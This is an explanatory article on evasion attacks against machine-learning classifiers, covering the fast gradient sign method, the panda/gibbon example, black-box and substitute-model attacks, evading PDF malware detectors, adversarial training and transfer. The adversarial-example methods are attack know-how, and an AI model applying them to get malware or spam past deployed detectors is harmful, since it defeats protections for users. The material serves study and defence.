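# Evasion attacks on deployed classifiers: the fast gradient sign method, altered images and altered text

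## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The attacker might alter some pixels of a photograph, the surface of a road sign, or the spelling of a word in a comment, but does not alter the model. In the cases researchers study most, a person would still give the right answer for the altered input. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation.

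An evasion attack usually targets a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Many classifiers keep someone from getting what they want. A spammer gains when a filter lets spam through, and a malware writer gains when a scanner passes a malicious file.

### From an input to a loss

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, as input. A grey-scale image has one feature per pixel, often on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model uses the features and its own internal numbers, called weights, to compute one score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

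Take an image of only four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4), and suppose that it shows a cat. A toy classifier with two classes might compute its scores like this:

- cat score = 3x₁ − x₂ + x₃
- dog score = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₄

The scores are 1.9 for cat and 1.5 for dog, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The classifier's label, cat, is correct by a small margin.

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how badly the model did on an example. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Here it is −ln 0.60, about 0.51. It would be zero if the model gave the cat a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. A training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes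 as each weight changes. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

The loss J(θ, x, y) is a function of the weights θ, the input x and the correct label y. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, but an attacker can hold θ fixed and differentiate with respect to x. The result is the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each input feature changes. For the toy image it is roughly (−0.8, +0.8, −0.4, +0.8). Darkening the first and third pixels or brightening the second and fourth raises the loss, and the third pixel has half the effect of the others. In a deep network, the routine that computes the training gradients also computes the input gradient if it runs all the way back to the input, so the attacker needs only that routine and access to the weights.

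### The size of a change

With no limit on the changes, an attacker could swap the picture of the cat for a picture of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. Researchers therefore set a budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. They measure the perturbation's size with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of features changed, although it is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense.

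Here are two ways to alter the four-pixel cat:

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L0 | Probability of "cat" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 0, 0, +0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.27 |
| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.43 |

Both changes turn the label into "dog". Spreading the change over all the pixels makes it smaller by L∞ and L2 but larger by L0, so a claim that an attack needs "only a small change" is unclear unless the norm is given. An L0 limit suits an attacker who can alter only a few words or a patch of a picture, while an L∞ limit suits faint changes across a whole image. None of these norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can be a large change by all three, though hardly anyone would notice it.

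### What the attacker wants, knows and can ask

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts the model by inserting or modifying training examples or by tampering with its parameters. Evasion happens after deployment, and the attacker changes only the model's inputs. Model extraction also happens after deployment, but it aims to obtain information about the model, such as its architecture or weights, so the taxonomy classifies it as a privacy attack. Some attacks combine these categories. A backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and later shows the model the same pattern.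 An attacker who has extracted a good copy of a model can also use it to prepare an evasion attack.

An evasion attack may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The two are the same when a classifier has only two classes, but with a thousand classes, getting a picture of a cat labeled as anything else is a much less restrictive goal than getting it labeled as an ostrich.

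Evasion attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings, and can compute the input gradient directly. Few outsiders know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for studying white-box attacks anyway, which is that they test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or may know how the system turns an object into features and have data similar to the training set. A successful white-box attack does not prove that an outsider could do the same, and withstanding a weak black-box attack is poor evidence that a system is safe.

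Black-box attackers differ again in what the target returns to them:

- **Scores.** If the service reports a confidence for each class, the attacker can nudge the input, watch the confidence move and estimate the gradient from the differences. This is a score-based attack.
- **Labels only.** A decision-based attack has to work from the final label. The earliest method, the Boundary Attack, takes random steps along the border between two classes and throws away the steps that fail.
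- **No answers at all.** The attacker can build adversarial examples on a substitute model, one trained or downloaded to stand in for the target, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Substitutes are useful to attackers with query access too, since the target's answers can serve as training labels.

NIST is now revising this taxonomy. Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others (2026) released the initial public draft of a successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102 E2026), on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft keeps the old dimensions (learning method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge) and still lists evasion among its keywords. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI". The change follows a September 2026 executive order, according to Biometric Update's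 *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The emphasis has also moved to agentic systems, which act as well as make predictions, and the draft has a new index of attacks on them, according to NIST's bulletin (2026). Neither the draft's abstract nor the bulletin mentions any change to the treatment of evasion.

### Two discoveries in 2013

Spammers and the researchers who studied them knew about evasion well before deep learning, and researchers working on linear spam filters described it mathematically in 2004. Two groups independently developed the gradient-based form in 2013.

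Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came from computer security. Their paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, considers a detector that computes a number g(x) for each file and flags the file as malicious when g(x) is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for a file x that makes g(x) as low as possible while staying within a distance d_max of the original. A score just below zero would be enough to evade the detector, but the defender could undo that by moving the threshold slightly, so the attacker aims for a score well below zero. The search takes small steps down the gradient of g with respect to the input and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the file back to the region's edge. Later work calls this projected gradient descent.

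Biggio and colleagues tested the method on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that adds up weighted features) missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. They then tested an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but did not have the trained model. This attacker collected 100 files, had the target label them, trained a substitute on the labeled files and succeeded only slightly less often.

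Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because g was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled where it started. When the researchers added a term that moved the malicious file towards the features of known harmless files, the search progressed and the attack succeeded against the networks too. The networks had seemed robust because the attack was weak, and many later defences seemed robust for the same reason. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection (2018)*, a survey of attacks on PDF scanners, credits these experiments with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time; an earlier study had reported the opposite.

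The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), was studying how deep networks represent images, not looking for a security hole. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* questioned the common assumption that a tiny change to a picture leaves the predicted class unchanged. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labelled x + r as l and every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they approximated it by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on the wrong label. They repeated the search with different weightings until the network assigned the label l. The paper introduced the term "adversarial example".

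On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the method altered photographs so that they looked unchanged but the network labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. The errors therefore depend on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size, and random noise almost never points in a direction that causes them.

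Szegedy and colleagues also reported that adversarial examples made for one network fooled others, even networks trained on entirely different images. This finding became influential, although the effect they measured was modest for small alterations. Digits altered just enough to fool one small network raised the error of a similar network, trained on the other half of the data, to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The error reached 43% only when the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1.

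The search was also slow, since each image needed its own optimisation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples (2014)* says this made it impractical at the time to train networks on adversarial examples. The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, which replaces the search with a single step.

### Counting the errors

One group reported its results as missed detections and the other as accuracy. Later papers often use three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker intended.

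Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attacker then alters images so that the model misclassifies 600 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90% and accuracy under attack is 30%. The attack's success rate is 67% if the attacker targeted only the 900 correctly classified images, or 70% if the attacker targeted all 1,000 and the 100 existing mistakes count as successes. A success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator, and all of these figures depend on how hard the attacker tried.

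### What deployment adds

Both 2013 groups attacked models on their own computers. A classifier inside a product or an online service is harder to attack because its owner normally keeps the weights secret. The attacker therefore cannot compute the input gradient directly and has to rely on substitute models and queries to the classifier.

A provider can charge for queries, cap them, or notice a customer who sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures. Vassilev and colleagues describe the number of queries as the main difficulty of black-box attacks, and report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. Sending that many is easy if the service has a generous free tier, but much harder if it locks an account after a few failures.

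A service usually preprocesses a file before passing it to the model. It may shrink, crop or compress an image, or strip the formatting from a text, and a finely tuned perturbation may not survive. The attacker also has to submit a real file, since a virus scanner doesn't accept a list of feature values. If the features are keyword counts in a PDF, the attacker can simply raise them by adding objects to the file. Biggio and colleagues point out that other features, such as counts of short overlapping sequences, are much harder to turn back into a working file.

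A deployed classifier is one part of a system that acts on the label. For example, a mail gateway quarantines a message, a car brakes, or a comment goes to a moderator. Whether a wrong label does harm depends on that next step. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages in which security analysts examine the inputs that the model marks as uncertain, so an attacker who only makes the model uncertain still has the page reviewed by a person.

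## The fast gradient sign method and the panda image

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all then at Google, published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in December 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM needs one gradient and one step, while the 2013 search needed many. The researchers derived it by working out a one-line formula for the worst small change to a linear model's input, then treating a deep network as if it were linear.

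### The worst change to a linear score

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" begins with the precision of the input. A digital image often stores 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 levels of brightness, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not change its answer because of differences that the camera or file format would discard, but a linear classifier with enough inputs can.

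A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score(x) = w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Adding a perturbation η (the Greek letter eta) to the input changes the score by w·η. Under an L∞ budget, each ηᵢ may take any value between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If wᵢ is positive, ηᵢ = +ε raises the score most. If wᵢ is negative, ηᵢ = −ε does. Either way that feature contributes ε|wᵢ|, which gives:

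η = ε·sign(w), and the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The sign function replaces every positive number in a list with +1 and every negative number with −1, and leaves zeros alone. An attacker who wants a lower score uses −ε·sign(w), and the score falls by the same amount. No other perturbation within the budget moves it further. (The paper's own text gives the perturbation as sign(w), without the ε, but this is a slip, since the next sentence includes ε in the size of the effect.)

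If the input has n features and the weights have an average size of m, the score changes by ε·m·n. Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument on the factor n. The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many features the input has, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to their number. Many changes that are each too small to notice can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

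### A worked example with 784 pixels

Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. Suppose a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s has weights that are all either +0.05 or −0.05, and it gives a picture of a 3 a score of +2.0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of 0.88 that the digit is a 3.

With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so all 784 together lower it by 3.92, to −1.92. The probability of a 3 drops to 0.13. Any ε above 0.051 would have been enough to push the score below zero.

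Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, each pixel still moves the score by 0.005, but about half of the moves raise it and half lower it. The standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so the label would change only if the total were more than 14 standard deviations from its average.

| Change to the image, ε = 0.1 | Change in score | Score afterwards | Probability of "3" |
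|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2.0 | 0.88 |
| Coin-toss noise | typically within ±0.14 | about 1.86 to 2.14 | about 0.87 to 0.89 |
| −ε·sign(w) | −3.92 | −1.92 | 0.13 |

For an input with n features, the worst perturbation is √n times as strong as typical noise when all the weights have the same size. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, which has 150,528 features.

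In these sums, every pixel can move both ways, but in a real MNIST image most pixels are already black or white. Suppose that all 784 are at 0 or 1 and that the attack would push half of them out of range. Those pixels stay where they are, the score falls by only 1.96, and the picture keeps its label with a score of +0.04. Raising ε slightly, to 0.103, would change the label.

### From a linear score to a deep network

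The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the pixels, but over a short enough distance a straight line approximates it well. The first-order approximation is:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The first term on the right does not depend on η. The second is the dot product of the perturbation with a fixed list of numbers, which is the same quantity that the attacker maximised for the linear score, with the input gradient in the place of w. The same argument gives the same kind of answer, and the altered image is:

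x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. As before, y is the correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the input gradient, which has one number per pixel (or three per pixel in a colour image). The attack leaves θ unchanged and changes every pixel's value by ε.

The attack runs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It then takes the sign of each component of the gradient, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image.

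The four-pixel cat in the previous section had an input gradient of roughly (−0.8, +0.8, −0.4, +0.8), which FGSM turns into the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) at ε = 0.1. The third pixel moves as far as the others despite its smaller effect, because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one leaves no less room to change the rest. Under an L2 limit, changing each pixel in proportion to its gradient would be more effective.

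Leaving out the sign function produces a different attack. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which documents a widely known set of attack programs, prints the FGSM formula without it. Applied literally to the cat, that version would change the pixels by 0.08, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.08. The largest change would depend on how steep the loss was, instead of being equal to ε.

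### Keeping pixels valid and choosing the wrong label

The 2014 formula can produce pixel values darker than black or brighter than white, so most programs clip them to the nearest end of the range. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the rule for pixels stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Each altered value must lie within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. If a pixel has a value of 250 and the attack adds 8, the result is 255. A single FGSM step never changes a pixel by more than ε, so the ε limit matters only for attacks that repeat the step.

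FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it is untargeted, since it only raises the loss on the correct label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into a thousand classes, the result can be trivial, such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also used a version aimed at a chosen class:

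x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

In the targeted version, the loss measures how far the network is from giving the attacker's label, y_target. The attacker wants to lower this loss, so the plus sign becomes a minus. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same perturbation, but with more classes they usually give different ones. Kurakin and colleagues often chose as the target the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image.

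The success of a single step towards a chosen class depends heavily on the class. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a related method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. A single step along the gradient of the chosen class's probability made the network classify the noise as that class every time for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. The average over the ten classes was 75.3%. These were not evasion attacks, since noise has no correct label, but an attacker who starts from a real picture faces the same difficulty. The researchers expected success rates to be lower with more classes, because a step towards one class may also raise the score of another.

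### Where one step is enough

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. The model's loss depends on the image only through the score, and it rises whenever the score of the correct class falls. The change that lowers that score the most therefore also raises the loss the most, and the signs of the weights give that change directly.

The straight-line estimate of the loss can still be far off. In the 784-pixel example, the estimated rise is 0.47, but the loss actually rises by 1.93, from 0.13 to 2.06. This error does not weaken the attack, because the best direction is the same at every point along the way.

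This guarantee fails even for a linear model if it has three or more classes. The model's input gradient mixes the weights of all the classes according to their current probabilities, which change as the image changes. The class that looks easiest to reach at the start may not be the easiest to reach with a full step of size ε.

In a deep network, the scores are not a linear function of the pixels. Many networks are piecewise linear, and a step that changes every pixel at once can cross from one piece into another, where some of the gradient signs computed at the start are wrong. The loss may even rise and then fall again before the step ends. Goodfellow and colleagues still expected FGSM to work, because designers deliberately choose components that behave almost linearly, to make networks easier to train.

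On ImageNet, that expectation was only partly correct. In the physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier, with all 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set. At the smallest budget (ε), 2 brightness levels out of 255, FGSM halved the share of correct first guesses. Larger budgets made little further difference until ε reached 32. Accuracy fell towards zero only as ε approached 128. By then people could not recognise the pictures either, so those failures hardly count as evasion.

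In their paper on training at scale, Kurakin and colleagues reported FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for all budgets between 2 and 32, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget changed the rate by only about six percentage points. With the version aimed at the least likely class, the network's accuracy was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16, so the step at 16 did slightly less damage than the step at 8. This cannot happen with a linear two-class model, where a larger budget always moves the score further, but it is consistent with a step that overshoots. Attacks that take many small steps recompute the gradient as they go and find far more errors within the same budget.

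### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights, a label for the image, and enough computing time for one forward and one backward pass, which is roughly the time needed to process one image once during training. NIST's 2025 taxonomy accordingly lists FGSM as a white-box evasion attack that uses a single iteration of gradient optimisation.

An attacker without a label for the image can use the network's own prediction, which is usually correct for a good classifier. The weights are harder to get, and an attacker without them has to run FGSM on a substitute model.

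### The panda

The first figure in the 2014 paper shows three pictures in a row: a panda, a square of coloured static, and what looks like the same panda. The attack targeted GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of ImageNet photographs, and changed each pixel by at most ε = 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the first picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the last "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure.

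The static-like image in the middle of the figure shows the sign of the input gradient. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the figure amplifies this pattern to make it visible. The attack added only 0.007 times the pattern to the original image.

The figure of 0.007 is in the network's own units. Goodfellow and colleagues matched it to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that they had changed the 32-bit numbers that go into the network, but too little to alter the published 8-bit picture. The two pandas on the page are therefore the same picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also describes the perturbation as too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file.

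An attacker who had to upload a photograph to a service could not have used this example, because saving the file would have erased the attack. The demonstration required direct access to the numbers inside the program. Slightly larger budgets avoid this problem. Kurakin and colleagues counted ε in whole brightness levels, which an ordinary image file can store, and their smallest budget of two levels halved the accuracy of Inception v3.

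The panda is a single image, and GoogLeNet was not very confident in its original classification. This example shows that the attack can succeed and that the classifier can be more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. Measuring how often this happens requires tests on whole sets of images.

### Results on whole test sets

Goodfellow and colleagues reported results for a softmax classifier and a maxout network. The softmax classifier here is a linear model with one score per class. The maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

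| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model is a real version of the 784-pixel example. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s, and 99% after the attack. Since FGSM is exact for such a model, no other attack with the same budget could have caused more errors. The attack adds the same pattern to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. The researchers remarked that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between the two digits.

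The changes to the MNIST images were large enough for anyone to see. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.25 shifts each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should cope with changes of this size, as people do, because each pixel of a digit essentially records "ink" or "no ink". For CIFAR-10, they first rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The values of ε for the panda, MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are not directly comparable because their pixel scales differ.

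How the damage depends on the budget is easier to see in a later experiment. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, ran FGSM with clipping against a small convolutional network on all 10,000 MNIST test digits:

| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.12% | 96.05% | 87.43% | 71.08% | 48.59% | 27.18% | 14.11% |

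The program did not attack digits that the network already misclassified, but it counted them as errors, so the figures from ε = 0.05 onwards are accuracy under attack in the sense used here. According to Inkawhich, the changes become visible at about ε = 0.15. They are plain at 0.3, although people can still read the digits. The network therefore kept most of its accuracy at budgets small enough to escape notice, whereas on ImageNet, changes of two brightness levels were enough to cause most of the loss of accuracy. Accuracy under attack depends on the model as well as the budget. At ε = 0.25, Inkawhich's network got 27% of the digits right and the maxout network of 2014 got 10.6%.

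The maxout network was, on average, almost 98% confident in its wrong answers. If the operator of a deployed system sent only low-confidence inputs to a person for review, most of the adversarial examples that fooled such a network would get through.

### Training on the attack

An attack that costs one backward pass is cheap enough to run on every training image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an average of two losses, one on the original image and one on the image after FGSM:

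αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y), with α = 0.5

In adversarial training, the program builds new adversarial examples at every step, using the current weights. The sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so when the program adjusts the weights, it treats the perturbation as fixed and ignores how the attack will change in response.

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600 and used its error on adversarial examples to decide when to stop training. Five runs averaged 0.782% error, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training. The 0.782% average was the best published result for networks that get no information about how the pixels are arranged, though it was not statistically distinguishable from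 an earlier result of 0.79%. This gain does not seem to carry over to harder tasks. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Resistance to the attack improved far more, with the error rate on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

That measurement had a possible flaw. FGSM uses the correct label to build the altered image, so a network trained on such images may learn to infer the label from traces that the method leaves. Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Networks that they had trained on FGSM examples classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. They also tested the 2014 MNIST network, counting the digits that it labelled correctly when the attack used the true label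 but incorrectly when it did not. At ε = 0.3, where the effect was strongest, they found 79 in 10,000. Leaking on that scale cannot explain a drop in error of more than 70 percentage points, so the improvement against FGSM was real. However, FGSM is a one-step attack, and Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which they trained with a one-step method, gained almost no protection from attacks with many steps.

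Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training with random noise would work as well as adversarial training. They trained one maxout network with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with a random amount between −ε and +ε added. The first misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples and the second 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the network trained on unaltered images. Both noise-trained networks gave their wrong answers with more than 97% confidence.

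The worked example shows why training on noisy images did not help. Coin-toss noise moved the score by about 0.14, while the attack moved it by 3.92, so noisy training images are almost never hard for the network to classify. Noise can even make an image easier to classify by moving it away from the boundary between classes. FGSM picks an image within the budget that is especially hard for the network.

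In logistic regression, the attack always lowers the score of the correct class by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, is ordinary training with that amount subtracted from the score. Smaller weights make the subtraction smaller. This resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. But once the score is high enough, the subtraction hardly changes the loss, while the weight-decay penalty remains.

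Adversarial training worked well on MNIST at ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer of a maxout network did not. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve its accuracy on new images.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

FGSM is a standard first example in teaching. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial, last updated in January 2025, still presents it as one of the first and most popular attacks. But FGSM has long been a poor test of a model's robustness. Kurakin and colleagues advised against it in 2016 because of label leaking, and recommended one-step methods that do not use the true label.

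Most of the current research on FGSM concerns its use inside adversarial training, where its speed counts. Training against a multi-step attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), means several backward passes for every image at every step. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods, most of them built on a single FGSM-like step, using the same network and the same settings for each image set. They measured accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

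| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, as in 2014 | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM-PGI, which starts from earlier perturbations | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 minutes |
| LIET, which removes label information | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD, with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

The 2014 method was fast but clearly worse than the multi-step method, PGD. The improved one-step methods came within about a percentage point of PGD in well under half the time. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass it. Their results support "match" well, but the evidence for "surpass" is weak. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, LIET led PGD by 19.88% to 19.77%, a gap smaller than the variation between PGD runs. Pan and Yao also invented LIET themselves, although FGSM-PGI, by another group, did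 almost equally well on CIFAR-10.

The main difficulty with one-step training is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how, partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training images) while accuracy under FGSM climbs quickly. A developer who tested only with FGSM would conclude that the model was getting better. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), one-step training is weak because a single step is not enough to find the points where an attack would succeed.

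One common remedy is to move the image by a small random amount δ₀ first, and to compute the gradient there. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the resulting perturbation, before training, as:

δ = clip(δ₀ + ε·sign(∇J(θ, x + δ₀, y)))

Here ε is the length of the step, and clipping keeps the whole perturbation within a separately stated budget. The random start makes the perturbation less predictable, but it does not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. In Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs of a random-start method, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, which they interpreted as a sign of catastrophic overfitting and of sensitivity to the starting point. Researchers were still proposing explanations in November 2026, when *Catastrophic Overfitting is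 Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) appeared.

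## Why small changes fool a model, and why they fool other models too

FGSM succeeds because many networks are close enough to linear for a single step to find an error. Researchers still disagree about whether linearity is also why these errors exist. A full explanation has to account for both why models have this weakness and why adversarial examples transfer between them.

### Scattered pockets or broad regions

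In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost never rational, yet rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, tiny pockets of error might lie next to almost every image, although ordinary test images almost never land in one. Tanay and Griffin object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that this analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange pattern. The analogy also makes transfer puzzling, since two networks would need pockets in the same places.

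*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a linear account in which errors fill broad regions of the input space. To a first approximation, a perturbation raises the loss whenever its dot product with the input gradient is positive, so an attacker needs roughly the right direction and a large enough step. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occupy only tiny pockets.

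"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that attacks transfer between models because networks trained on a task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. A linear classifier learns similar weights even from different training images, so one perturbation should fool many models and push them towards the same wrong class.

They tested this by making adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and running them through two shallow models, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. Softmax regression is linear, while the RBF network is far from linear because it gives a class a high probability only near a central point for that class. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap exists because the RBF network made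 fewer errors on these examples. Where both models erred, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. With ten classes, a model picking a wrong class at random would agree about 11% of the time.

Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that about 65% of the examples the maxout network misclassified also fooled softmax regression, and about 29% fooled the RBF network. Transfer was therefore much stronger to the linear model, as the linear account predicts. The agreement on the wrong class is weaker evidence for that account, because some classes look alike and two competent classifiers might confuse the same pairs whether or not they are linear. The RBF network also agreed with softmax regression in 53.6% of their shared errors, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to a strong linear component in the RBF network. They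 acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the errors that transferred.

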